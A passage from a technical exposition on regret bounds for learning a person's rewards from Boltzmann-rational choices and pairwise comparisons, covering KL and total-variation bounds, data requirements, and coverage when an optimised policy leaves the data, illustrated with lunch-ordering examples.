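In a sequential task where the person's choices follow Q*, the same argument bounds the loss V*(s) − Q*(s, â) in each state. By the performance difference lemma, total regret is the expected discounted sum of these losses over the states the assistant visits, so if the bound is at most B in each of those states, total regret is at most B/(1 − γ). Applying the argument to whole paths instead of single actions may not give a useful bound, because 20 steps with four actions each give about a trillion paths, and even the most likely path may have a probability far smaller than δ.

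### The square root of KL

Pinsker's inequality turns a limit on KL divergence into one on total variation, δ ≤ √(KL/2), so for small KL the regret is at most about

√(2·KL) / (β q(â))

With two options, q(â) is at least 1/2 and this becomes √(8·KL)/β.

In this table, the inferred probabilities are 50% each, and the assistant breaks the tie by picking the worse option. This example shows that a tighter proof could not remove the square root from the bound.

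| True choice rates | KL(q‖p) | Regret, in units of 1/β | √(8·KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.223 | 1.386 | 1.336 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.0204 | 0.4055 | 0.4041 |
| 51% and 49% | 0.000200 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |

From the second row to the third, the KL divergence falls by a factor of about 100 and the regret by a factor of about 10. The actual regret is slightly above √(8·KL)/β in every row, so this expression approximates the bound but does not guarantee a limit on regret. The exact relation for a two-option tie is KL(q‖p) = log cosh(βr/2), where r is the regret. Substituting δ = √(KL/2) into the full formula gives a guaranteed bound. For the 60:40 person, this bound is 0.410/β, and the actual regret is 0.405/β.

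The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), is tighter than Pinsker's once the KL divergence exceeds about 1.594 (*On f-Divergences*, 2018). At that threshold, both bound the total variation by 0.89, so the tighter bound matters only when the inferred favourite has a probability above 0.89.

A similar square root appears in the theory of classification, where a learner minimises a convenient "surrogate" loss in the hope of also minimising its error rate. On a single menu the two problems nearly coincide, because the best guess at the person's next lunch is the dish they choose most often, which is also the dish the assistant should order. Maximum likelihood uses the logarithmic loss as its surrogate. Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, prove that piecewise-linear convex losses transfer to the target at a linear rate, while losses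 that are sufficiently far from piecewise linear transfer at a square-root rate. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) describes a related 2023 result by Bao, a square-root lower bound, measured against L1 distance, for the logarithmic loss, which is the loss associated with Shannon entropy.

A smooth loss can have a linear regret bound instead of a square-root one. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) constructs a smooth convex loss with a linear bound for any discrete target loss, using a specially designed rule for turning scores into predictions. Such a loss could make it easier to guarantee accurate guesses about lunch. But bounding the lost reward still requires dividing the limit on the guessing error p(a*) − p(â) by β p(â), so options that the person rarely picks would remain a problem.

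### The cumulative rate in Proposition 4

Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply their inequality to an assistant that revises its estimate every round. If KL(q‖p), added up over T rounds, is at most f(T), Proposition 4 says that total regret is O(f(T)), meaning at most a constant times f(T) for large T. The inequality in the proof appears to give a slower rate. An average KL divergence of f(T)/T allows a δ of √(f(T)/(2T)), and T rounds with a regret of about 2mδ/β each add up to

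(m/β) √(2T f(T))

This has order √(T f(T)), which exceeds f(T) whenever f grows more slowly than T.

The appendix's propositions for converting between kinds of guarantee do not remove the square root. Proposition 7 replaces the sequence of estimates with one drawn from a random round, and the expected KL divergence of that estimate is at most f(T)/T. Proposition 8 produces a single estimate for regret by taking the option that came out best in the most rounds, which multiplies the guarantee by m. The proof of Proposition 4 cites Proposition 8 for its last step, but that step has to go from a single estimate back to one per round. Proposition 9 covers that conversion, which multiplies the guarantee by at most log T. Bounding each round separately avoids all three conversions, since the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum of the square roots of the KL divergences to √(T f(T)).

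No proof can establish the faster rate with a constant that is the same for all reward functions. Suppose there are two dishes, 10,000 days and f(T) = 100. The assistant breaks a tie the wrong way every day, and the person's true preference is just strong enough for the KL divergence to be 0.01 a day. The regret is then 0.28/β a day and about 2,800/β in total, which matches √(8T f(T))/β.

The stated rate holds if the constant may depend on the person's rewards. In the canteen, q can make noodles as likely as curry only if KL(q‖p) is at least 0.0257, and it can make salad the most likely choice only if the divergence is at least 0.070. The regret on any day is therefore at most 20 times that day's KL divergence, and the total is at most 20 f(T). For two options with a small reward gap Δ, the constant is about 8/(β²Δ), which grows without limit as Δ approaches zero. Whether Proposition 4 is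 correct depends on whether its O notation allows a constant that varies with the rewards, and anyone quoting it should say which reading they mean.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues have no algorithm that provably keeps the cumulative KL divergence small for a person who is learning and becomes Boltzmann-rational over time. They conjecture that one exists for a single menu, with total divergence of order β√(mT), and expect the same kind of guarantee for regret to follow from Proposition 4. If the constant in the regret bound can depend on the gap, total regret would grow like √T, as they expect. A guarantee that covers every gap would grow like T^(3/4). Average regret per round would still approach zero, but cutting it by a factor of 10 would take 10,000 times as many rounds instead of 100 times as many.

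### Many options and a very bad favourite

Both δ and the KL divergence have to be small compared with q(â), and with many options q(â) can be tiny. Suppose the delivery service's 1,000 dishes include one that the person finds revolting. They would choose it once in a billion orders and like the other 999 equally. The assistant infers the same reward for every dish and breaks the tie by picking the revolting one. The total variation distance between p and q is only 0.001, because the distributions differ mainly on that dish, to which q gives a probability of 0.001. But the regret is log(0.001/0.000000001)/β = 13.8/β, and it would be larger still if the person chose the dish once in a trillion orders. The TV bound correctly gives no limit on the regret if δ is rounded to q(â), and only a very large one if δ is calculated exactly.

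Pinsker's inequality makes matters worse than they need to be when probabilities are small. It gives a useful bound only if the KL divergence is below 2q(â)², or 0.000002 for these 1,000 dishes. A refined version, which *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents for events with two outcomes, takes the size of the probability into account. Treat each dish as "this dish or any other", which cannot increase the KL divergence, and write K for the KL divergence between p and q. The refined inequality then gives

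p(â) ≥ q(â) − √(2 q(â) K)

p(a*) ≤ q(â) + √(2 q(â) K) + 2K

The lower limit is positive whenever K < q(â)/2, which is 0.0005 here. This threshold is 250 times the one from Pinsker's inequality. If K is 0.0001, for example, Pinsker's inequality allows δ to be as large as 0.007 and gives no bound on regret, while the refined version limits regret to 1.09/β. These limits hold for both orders of the KL divergence.

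### Which order of KL detects the bad favourite

Once K is larger than q(â), the order of p and q matters a great deal. For the revolting dish, KL(q‖p) is 0.0128 and KL(p‖q) is 0.0010. If the person's probability of choosing the dish fell toward zero, KL(q‖p) would grow without limit but KL(p‖q) would stay at about 0.0010. This is because KL(q‖p) multiplies the dish's log(q/p) by its inferred probability, which stays fixed at 0.001 while the logarithm grows. KL(p‖q) multiplies the logarithm by the person's own probability, which shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows.

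KL(q‖p) therefore limits regret even when the TV bound is infinite. Keep only the terms for "the favourite" and "anything else". The second of these is at least −q(â), so log(q(â)/p(â)) is at most 1 + KL(q‖p)/q(â). Since p(a*) cannot exceed 1,

Regret ≤ (1/β) [1 + KL(q‖p)/q(â) + log(1/q(â))]

For the revolting dish, this bound is 20.7/β, and the actual loss is 13.8/β. KL(p‖q) gives no such bound, because it can be about q(â) however large the regret is. Even with KL(q‖p), the analyst needs to compare the divergence with q(â). A divergence of 0.0128 seems small, but dividing it by q(â) = 0.001 gives 12.8.

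Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, find the same asymmetry when training a policy to approach a Boltzmann distribution over action values. They measure a policy by its "soft" value, which is its expected reward plus 1/β times its entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. On a single menu, their result implies that KL(q‖p)/β equals the soft value of p minus the soft value of q, both calculated under the true reward. In the canteen the difference is 0.050, of which 0.031 is lost reward and 0.019 comes from lost entropy. An assistant that orders at random from q instead of p therefore loses soft value in proportion to the KL divergence, whereas the regret of an assistant that always orders q's favourite can grow with the square root of that divergence.

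In sequential tasks, Chan and colleagues prove that the soft value improves exactly when this KL divergence falls on average over the states that the new policy visits. Reducing the divergence in the other order, KL(p‖q), can make the policy worse. In their counterexample, the old policy takes the bad action so rarely that KL(p‖q) is huge. The new policy almost always takes the bad action, but its probabilities are less extreme, so both KL(p‖q) and the value are lower. They also prove that a large enough reduction in KL(p‖q) guarantees improvement, but in tests with five actions, their condition often required nearly the largest possible reduction.

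The largest likelihood ratio q(a)/p(a), which compares one option under the two distributions, allows a conversion between the orders. If that ratio is t, then Chan and colleagues show that

KL(q‖p) ≤ κ(t) KL(p‖q), where κ(t) = (t log t + 1 − t)/(t − 1 − log t)

This κ is a function and is unrelated to the smallest probability above. For the revolting dish, t is a million and κ(t) is 12.8, which matches the ratio of the two KL divergences to three figures. In the canteen, t is 1.5 and κ(t) is 1.14, so the order of the arguments in the KL divergence hardly matters. It also mattered little in Chan and colleagues' discrete-action experiments and benchmark tasks. They suggest this may be because the action values there mostly had a single peak.

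Some applications call for the opposite order. *TMPO* (2026), a method for training image generators to produce varied outputs, minimises the KL divergence from a Boltzmann target to the policy, with the average taken under the target. This penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives no probability to something the target includes, which helps to preserve variety. The paper uses Pinsker's inequality to guarantee that each output's probability is within √(KL/2) of its target. This bound alone does not rule out the policy omitting an output whose target probability is below that figure, just as it does not rule out the assistant ordering the revolting dish.

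Maximum likelihood minimises KL(p‖q), which heavily penalises a model for giving very low probability to dishes the person often chooses, but only lightly penalises it for giving high probability to dishes the person would never choose. Switching to KL(q‖p) is not a simple remedy, because computing it requires the logarithm of p for every option to which q gives non-negligible probability, including options absent from the record. How well a finite record can determine p is the problem of estimating δ from data.

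### From rewards back to choices

The argument also runs in the other direction. If R̂ is within ε of R* for every option, then for every option a

exp(−2βε) ≤ q(a)/p(a) ≤ exp(2βε)

The log-probability log q(a) equals βR̂(a) minus the logarithm of the Boltzmann sum. Replacing R̂ by R* changes the first term by at most βε. It also changes each exponential in the sum by a factor of at most exp(βε), so the logarithm of the sum changes by at most βε, and log q(a) changes by at most 2βε in total. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this bound for β = 1, and *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) uses the general version, with 1/β written as a temperature. If an option's reward is too high by ε and all the others are too low by ε, the change approaches 2βε as the option's probability approaches zero.

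This gives a way to test a claim about how accurate the rewards are. If the canteen rewards are accurate to within 0.1 and β is 1, every ratio q(a)/p(a) must lie between 0.82 and 1.22. The ratio for noodles is 1.5, so the rewards are not that accurate, and a long enough fresh record of lunches would show this. Passing the test is less conclusive, especially when β is low. If β is 0.01, rewards that are wrong by 5 change the choice probabilities by at most about 10% of their values.

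By Hoeffding's lemma, a reward error of ε limits the KL divergence to at most β²ε²/2 in either direction. Substituting this into the regret bound √(8·KL)/β gives 2ε, the same as the basic inequality. The regret bound takes a square root because a small reward error has a quadratic effect on the KL divergence but a linear effect on regret.

With many options, converting a limit on reward error into a limit on choice probabilities and then into a regret bound gives a looser result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the fact that a reward error of ε changes no choice probability by more than βε/2, and the same limit holds for total variation. Substituting δ = βε/2 into the bound with m options gives a regret bound of about mε when mβε is small. This matches the basic inequality's 2ε for two options but is 500 times as large for 1,000, so an analyst who already has a limit on the reward error is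 better off using the basic inequality directly.

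## How much human data the bound needs

The regret bounds based on choice probabilities need a value for δ, the error in those probabilities. If the person follows the Boltzmann model, the length of the record determines how large that error can plausibly be.

### From counts to probabilities

Suppose the record holds n choices from one menu of m options and the person's probabilities p stay fixed. Each option has its own free reward, so q is simply the observed frequencies. Let δ now be the largest error in any single option's frequency, which is all that the regret bound's proof requires. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws can stray from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − α it gives

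δ ≤ √(log(2m/α) / (2n))

For 20 lunches, three dishes and α = 5%, this limit is 0.35. The actual error was 0.15, but the assistant cannot know that, so it has to use δ = 0.35. The regret bound is then about 2, more than twice the worst possible loss. With 240 lunches the limit falls to 0.1, which is half of curry's lead over noodles, so curry ranks first and the regret is zero. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and about 50 lunches are enough to put curry first 95% of the time.

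### From probabilities to rewards

Proposition 5 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues asks for more than the right order. It bounds the error in every reward. Fix the sum of the rewards, so that the constant is settled. The error in option a's reward is then

R̂(a) − R*(a) = (1/β) [log(q(a)/p(a)) − the average of log(q/p) over all options]

The slope of the logarithm between p(a) and q(a) is at most 1/κ, where κ is the smallest probability that p or q gives to any option. So log p(a) and log q(a) differ by at most δ/κ, and subtracting the average difference can at most double this bound. The error in each reward is therefore at most 2δ/(βκ).

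The difference between two options' errors obeys the same limit, because the average cancels. Using the range of D in the basic inequality therefore gives a regret of at most 2δ/(βκ), half the bound from the 2ε version. For the canteen, this reduces the earlier bound through reward errors from 4.0 to 2.0.

Suppose the assistant wants to estimate all three canteen rewards to within 0.1, with 95% confidence and β = 1. Salad has the smallest probability, 0.2, so δ has to be just under 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees this accuracy after about 26,400 lunches, or 72 years at one a day. A large-sample normal approximation suggests that roughly 1,300 lunches would actually be enough.

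Part of this gap comes from the treatment of rare options. The frequency of an option with probability κ has a standard deviation of about √(κ/n), so its logarithm is off by about 1/√(κn). Proposition 5 allows for an error of 1/(κ√n) because it assumes every frequency is as noisy as a fair coin's. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether their bounds are tight. For a person with fixed choice probabilities, the dependence on κ is not tight, since a Chernoff bound, which accounts for an option's rarity, requires a number of choices that grows like 1/κ instead of 1/κ².

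### What β does

If the rewards span a range B, the worst option's probability can be nearly as small as exp(−βB)/m, which happens when all the other options are about equally good. The factor 1/(βκ) can then grow as large as

m·exp(βB)/β

This expression is smallest at β = 1/B, where it equals about 2.7mB. It rises on either side because near-random and near-perfect choices both provide little information about the size of a reward gap.

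The table gives the approximate number of choices needed to estimate a reward gap of 1 between two options to within 0.1, with 95% confidence.

| β | Worse option chosen | Choices needed | Choices required by the 1/(βκ) bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 150,000 | 330,000 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 6,500 | 21,000 |
| 1 | 27% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 2.4 | 8% | 900 | 19,000 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2,500 | 660,000 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 100,000 | 3.6 billion |

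The bound has the right shape as a function of β, but it overstates how much data is needed when the human's choices are less noisy (higher β). Among the values in the table, the bound is smallest at β = 1, while the amount of data actually needed is smallest at β = 2.4.

A high β is a problem only for someone who needs to estimate all the rewards. If the canteen's customer had a β of 10, they would choose salad about once in 10,000 lunches, and estimating its reward would take many years. But a dozen curry lunches in a row would already guarantee, with 95% confidence, that ordering curry loses less than 0.1. The regret bound depends on q(â), the frequency of the dish that the assistant orders, not on κ. An assistant that orders only from the menu it watched the person use can therefore avoid the exponential factor.

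### When the person is still learning

Proposition 5 also covers someone who is still finding out what they like. Each day this person follows the Boltzmann formula with their own current estimate of the rewards. The largest error in each day's estimate, added up over n days, comes to at most f(n). The observed frequencies then approach the average of the person's past choice probabilities, which can differ from p by as much as (β/2)·f(n)/n. With probability at least 1 − α, for every n up to N by which the person has tried every option, no reward is wrong by more than

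(2/(βκ)) √(2 log(2mN/α)/n) + f(n)/(κn)

The first term is sampling error. It has a 2 where Hoeffding's inequality has ½, so it requires four times as much data. The constant is larger because the proof assumes only that one choice can move a count by up to 1 in either direction from its expected value, although the possible values span an interval of length 1. The second term is the effect of the person's mistakes. A higher β makes choices more sensitive to a mistaken estimate, but it also makes the inversion less sensitive to the resulting error in the frequencies. These effects cancel, so β affects the second term only through κ.

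Suppose a new employee orders at random for 100 lunches and then knows the dishes perfectly. After 1,000 lunches, the expected frequencies are 48.3%, 30.3% and 21.3%, and curry's inferred lead over salad is 0.82 instead of 0.92. More frequent observation over the same period would not remove this error. It shrinks only if the early lunches become a smaller part of the record or the analyst discards them. Here the second term allows an error of up to 0.24 in a single reward, but the largest actual error is about 0.05.

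How quickly the person learns can matter more than sampling error. If f(n) = √n, both terms shrink like 1/√n, but the sampling term has an extra logarithm, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that sampling error dominates. That is true for a fixed β and a long enough record. But for three dishes, 10,000 lunches and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 10.6/β times the learning term, so the learning term is larger when β is above 10.6. If f(n) = n^0.9, halving the learning term takes about a thousand times as many choices.

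A person can take a long time to try every option when there are many. Someone who likes 1,000 dishes equally needs about 7,500 orders on average to try them all.

For sequential tasks, Proposition 6 applies the same argument in each state, with the number of visits to that state in place of n. The guarantee weights each state's error by the square root of the share of time the person spent there. A state visited once in 10,000 steps gets a weight of 0.01, so its estimates can be very inaccurate without adding much to the total. If the assistant spends most of its time in that state, the guarantee does little to bound the assistant's regret.

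### A person who stops making mistakes

In the canteen, a Boltzmann person with a fixed β loses an average of 0.34 per lunch through mistakes, however long they have eaten there. A no-regret learner, whose average loss approaches zero, may stop making mistakes, and then nobody can reliably recover the full reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with two reward functions. Suppose the person orders curry every day. All three dishes may be worth 1/3, or curry may be worth 1 and the others 0. The record is the same in both cases, but the two values for curry differ by 2/3, so each day's estimate is wrong by at least 1/3 in at least one case. The two functions also imply different Boltzmann distributions, so the same example rules out a small KL divergence.

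An assistant in the same canteen can ignore all this and order curry, but problems arise when the task changes. If curry sells out, the assistant has no basis for choosing between noodles and salad. If the price of curry rises by an amount worth 0.3 to the person, the assistant can't tell whether curry is still the best choice. In a sequential task, copying the person's last action in each state adds at most one unit of regret per state to the person's own regret. But knowing someone's usual route to work doesn't help much in predicting which detour they would prefer when a bridge closes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that knowing only the best action may not be very useful in practice, and that one may want a reward that still leads to good behaviour in a different environment.

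Copying the last action also works poorly for a Boltzmann person. It reproduces the person's habit, so it loses the same 0.34 per lunch, whereas ordering the dish the person orders most often eventually loses nothing. An analyst therefore has to decide which kind of person produced the record before choosing an estimator.

### Pairwise comparisons

Much preference data consists of comparisons between two options drawn from a vast set, such as all possible answers to a question. The set is too large to count how often a person picks each option, so analysts usually assume that options share structure. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is linear in d known features, R*(a) = θ*·φ(a). They also set β to 1, so rewards are in units of 1/β. For a language model, the features φ are usually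 the output of the pre-trained network without its last layer.

Let xᵢ be the difference between the features of the two options in comparison i. If the data determine θ, maximum likelihood satisfies, with probability at least 1 − α,

√( (1/n) Σ ((θ̂ − θ*)·xᵢ)² ) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/α)) / (c²n) )

The left-hand side is the data-weighted norm of the error in θ, which is the root mean square error in the estimated reward gaps over the pairs the person compared. This norm does not depend on how many options exist. Error in θ along a feature direction in which the compared options never differed adds nothing to it, however large that error is.

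C is a universal constant, and c is the curvature constant:

c = 1 / (2 + exp(B) + exp(−B))

B is the largest reward gap the analyst allows for between two options. The exponents in the lemma need the full gap, as in its proof, but the printed statement has half of it.

The minimum of the average log loss can't lie further from the true θ than about the loss's slope at the true θ divided by its curvature. The slope would be zero with unlimited data, but with n comparisons, random variation gives it a size of about √(d/n). A comparison with a reward gap g contributes curvature p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better option wins. This contribution falls from 1/4 at g = 0 to c at g = B, so the proof divides by c and gets a bound of about √(d/n)/c.

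With explicit constants, the right-hand side becomes (1/c)·√((d + 2√(dt) + 2t)/n), where t = log(1/α). Suppose a delivery service describes its dishes by ten features, no two dishes differ by more than 1 in reward, and the service wants a root mean square error of 0.1 with 95% confidence. Then c is 0.197 and the bound requires about 70,000 comparisons. The other rows of the table change only B.

| Largest gap B | Worse option wins at that gap | Comparisons required by the bound | Large-sample estimate, all gaps equal to B |
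|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 70,000 | 9,300 |
| 2 | 12% | 240,000 | 17,000 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 61 million | 280,000 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1.3 trillion | 40 million |

For large B, each extra unit of B multiplies the bound by about 7.4. The last column still grows exponentially, but more slowly, like 1/c instead of 1/c². The bound is loose for the same reason as in Proposition 5. A lopsided comparison has less random variation as well as less curvature, and the proof uses only the loss of curvature.

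Comparing whole trajectories makes the problem worse. A reward gap of 0.5 per step adds up to 10 over 20 steps, so a modest gap per step can lead to the case in the last row.

Zhu and colleagues also consider nonlinear rewards, such as those from a network with all its parameters trained. Their bound then has an extra term that does not shrink as n grows and is proportional to how strongly the reward function curves in its parameters. They leave removing this term as an open problem, so the table does not apply to reward models trained this way.

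### Which pairs to compare

For a single menu where each option has its own reward, the data-weighted norm depends on the graph that joins every pair of options the person has compared. The graph must be connected. If people compare curries only with curries and salads only with salads, we cannot learn from any amount of data whether they prefer curry to salad. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove upper and lower bounds on the best possible error that depend on the spectrum of this graph's Laplacian matrix. Suppose ten dishes have nearly equal rewards. If people compare only neighbours in a chain, estimating the gap between the two end dishes equally accurately takes nine times as many comparisons as it would if the comparisons were spread evenly over all pairs.

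When two rewards are far apart, estimating the gap through a chain of intermediate options can take far fewer comparisons than estimating it directly. Suppose a best and a worst dish differ by 10, and nine others lie between them at intervals of 1. Estimating the full gap to within 0.1 takes about 8.5 million direct comparisons of the two extremes. Comparing neighbours and adding up the ten gaps takes about 195,000 comparisons in total. An analyst who can choose the pairs can therefore avoid most of the exponential constant, which is unavoidable when the data consist of lopsided pairs.

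Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee regret below a constant times Λ√(d/n), where Λ measures how well the data cover the best policy. A cautious, or pessimistic, version of maximum likelihood matches this bound in d, n and Λ. They call it optimal up to constant factors, but its upper bound contains 1/c and the lower bound does not, so their result leaves open whether the exponential constant is needed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proves a lower bound for learning from a limited number of Bradley–Terry comparisons. This bound depends on the size of the label noise relative to the spread of the true rewards.

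Work on online learning, where the system chooses new pairs as it goes, has made the most progress on the constant. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how two natural ways of choosing pairs can fail. One earlier method draws both options from the current policy. In the paper's example, one option is worth 1 and two are worth 0, and the method can keep comparing the two bad options. If the reward range the method allows for is ten times the weight of its penalty for leaving a reference policy, it has at least a 16% chance of staying at least 0.5 below the optimum for about 11,000 rounds. The other approach compares the current policy's choice with one from a fixed reference policy. When the reference is poor, the current policy wins almost every comparison, so the comparisons provide little information about how to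 improve it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, solve the second problem by replacing the opponent as learning proceeds. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, runs in about R_max stages, where R_max is the reward range. Each stage looks for a policy that beats a fixed opponent nearly as often as the best policy would. If the opponent is weak, the best policy beats it almost always, so the new policy must win well over half the time, which makes it better than the opponent by at least a constant amount. The new policy then becomes the next opponent. Once the opponent is within 1 in reward of the policy's choices, a loss in reward is at most 20·R_max times the corresponding loss in win probability, with no exponential factor.

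The total number of comparisons is of order d·R_max⁷/ε² for a regret of ε, up to logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in R_max, but ignoring constants, R_max⁷ exceeds exp(R_max) when R_max is between about 1.2 and 21. At a reward gap of 21, the worse option wins about once in a billion comparisons. The theorem assumes that the preference probability itself is linear in d features, whereas Zhu and colleagues assume a linear reward. An appendix extends the result to more general models.

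The experiments support the mechanism but do not show a large gain. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for three rounds and scored it with the preference model used in training. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, against 73.0% and 72.4% for two earlier methods. In a separate test, they compared drawing both answers from the current policy with drawing one from the initial policy. After two rounds, the win rates against the initial model were almost the same, at 87.0% and 86.8%, but the average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09. Two policies can therefore have similarly high win rates against a weak opponent despite a real difference in reward.

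Li and Yan propose comparing answers from two consecutive policies, and prove a regret bound that is polynomial in every parameter, which removes the exponential dependence on the reward range r. Their theorem covers only a single menu of options. For pure reward maximisation over m options and T rounds, the bound is of order (m^1.5 r^1.5 + m²r)√T, up to logarithmic factors. When m is larger than r, getting the average regret below ε takes on the order of m⁴r²/ε² rounds. For 1,000 options, m⁴ is a trillion, so the bound is useful only for short menus.

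*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of samples needed from about 1/ε² to about 1/ε, but it measures regret on a different objective, reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from a reference policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the bound for online learning with general preferences still contains a factor of exp(η). Converting such a guarantee into ordinary regret also requires a bound on the reward lost to the KL penalty. For three options and a uniform reference, that loss is at most log(3)/η. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires an η of about 11, which makes exp(η) about 59,000.

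## When the optimised policy leaves the data

A record of any length bounds only the average error of the inferred reward, weighted by how often each option appears in the data. But regret depends on the error at the option the assistant picks, which may hardly appear there.

Suppose a delivery service's ordering assistant infers a reward for every dish. Fermented shark appears in the data with probability 0.0001, and the assistant overestimates its reward by 10 but gets every other dish right. The shark adds only 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001 to the average absolute error, so the estimate looks very accurate by this measure. But if the shark's true reward is 9.9 below the best dish's, its inferred reward is 0.1 above it. The assistant therefore orders shark every day, and the person loses 9.9 in true reward each time.

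### Why optimisation finds the errors

An assistant that picks the option with the highest inferred reward tends to pick one with a positive error. Suppose 1,000 dishes have true rewards and errors drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The errors average zero across the menu, but the dish with the highest inferred reward has an average error of about 2.3. Its true reward also averages about 2.3, while the best dish's averages about 3.2, so the average regret is about 0.9.

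Rare dishes make this worse because their errors are usually larger. If 100 of the 1,000 dishes are rare and their errors have a standard deviation of 5, one of those 100 nearly always has the highest estimated reward. Its true reward averages about 0.5, and regret rises to about 2.7. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for a reward model that has low error on the data but produces a policy with large regret.

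### Carrying an error bound from the data to a policy

Let μ be the data distribution over options and D = R̂ − R* the reward error, as before. We want to bound the average error under a policy π using what is known about the error under μ. In a sequential task, μ and π stand for occupancy measures, the discounted shares of time spent on each state and action, and the final bound is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

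The most direct method multiplies the average error by the maximum density ratio:

E_π|D| ≤ max(π/μ) × E_μ|D|

This requires μ to assign nonzero probability to everything π does. The constant K in the EPIC bound is a ratio of the same kind.

The second method applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the product of π/μ and |D|:

E_π|D| ≤ √( (1 + χ²(π‖μ)) × E_μ[D²] )

This inequality requires the average squared error, and μ must again cover π. The factor 1 + χ² equals the average of π/μ under π, so it never exceeds the maximum of π/μ and can be far smaller. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the inequality for pairwise comparisons, where D is the error in the reward gap between two answers. Its chi-square divergence is half the usual one, which changes the constants. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*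 (2026) also combines squared training error with a chi-square coefficient. It compares a policy's KL-penalised value under the learned and true rewards. The penalty is the same in both, so it cancels and leaves only the reward error.

Total variation gives a bound that works even where μ is zero:

E_π|D| ≤ E_μ|D| + (max|D| − min|D|) × TV(π, μ)

The regret bound requires a limit on the range of the error in the inferred reward over all options, including those absent from the data. It is useful only if the optimised policy π stays close to the data distribution μ.

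The KL version follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for every t > 0:

E_π[D] ≤ (1/t) × [ KL(π‖μ) + log E_μ exp(tD) ]

The average of exp(tD) has to be finite, so very large errors must be exponentially rare in the data. If the logarithm is at most t·E_μ[D] + t²σ²/2 for every t, as it is for normal errors with standard deviation σ, the best choice of t gives

E_π[D] ≤ E_μ[D] + σ√(2·KL(π‖μ))

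If the errors are bounded, half their range always works as σ. In the shark example, half the range is 5, but the smallest σ that works is 2.33.

The table applies all four to a policy that always orders the shark and to one that orders it 1% of the time and otherwise follows the data.

| | Always orders shark | Orders shark 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average error | 10 | 0.10 |
| Maximum density ratio | 10 | 0.10 |
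| Chi-square | 10 | 0.14 |
| Total variation | 10 | 0.10 |
| KL, with σ = 2.33 | 10 | 0.63 |

The maximum ratio does well here only because one dish has all the error. If every dish were wrong by 0.1, the ratio of 10,000 for the first policy would give a bound of 1,000, while the chi-square bound would still be 10. The chi-square bound is therefore usually the better choice for an analyst who has measured the squared error.

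### The chosen policy and the comparator

The basic inequality, Regret ≤ E_π̂[D] − E_π*[D], contains an error under each of two policies. Constants cancel, so let ε be the standard deviation of D under the data. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

Regret ≤ ε × [ √χ²(π̂‖μ) + √χ²(π*‖μ) ]

The data need to cover the best policy as well as the one the assistant chooses. If the example is reversed, so that the shark is really the best dish by 9.9 and the service underestimates it by 10, the average error is still 0.001, but the assistant never orders the shark and the person loses 9.9 a day. An assistant can avoid ordering an overestimated dish by staying close to the data, but it can't avoid missing an underestimated one without more data on that dish.

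The literature often calls coverage "concentrability". *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) defines the single-policy version as the maximum density ratio for the optimal policy, and the all-policy version as the maximum of that ratio over every policy the learner might return. An assistant that maximises R̂ without a penalty could return any of these policies, so its guarantee needs all-policy coverage. If it adds a suitable penalty, coverage of the comparator is enough.

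Learning may be impossible without that coverage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Rashidinejad and colleagues that if the optimal policy's coverage coefficient C is finite, the number of samples needed to learn from a fixed dataset with regret ε grows like C/ε². If C is infinite, no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than the policy that collected the data. When the data are comparisons, guarantees that require coverage of only one policy also depend on the person having a reward function. Huang and colleagues construct two problems with general preferences, which need not come from any reward, where the target policy's maximum density ratio is at most 2. However much data it has, every algorithm falls short of perfect performance, scored as 0, by at least 1/8 on one of the two problems.

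### When low test error guarantees low regret

In a paper presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Fluri and colleagues ask which data distributions rule out an error-regret mismatch. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper defines a data distribution as safe, for an allowed error ε and an allowed regret L, if every policy that meets two conditions has regret below L. The policy must be optimal for a learned reward, possibly minus a penalty, and that reward's average absolute error under the data must be at most ε. Error is measured as a fraction of the true reward's range, and regret as a fraction of the difference in value between the best and worst policies. The distribution is unsafe if even one reward function within the error limit has an optimal policy, under the same optional penalty, with regret of L or more, however unlikely a learner is to find that reward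 function.

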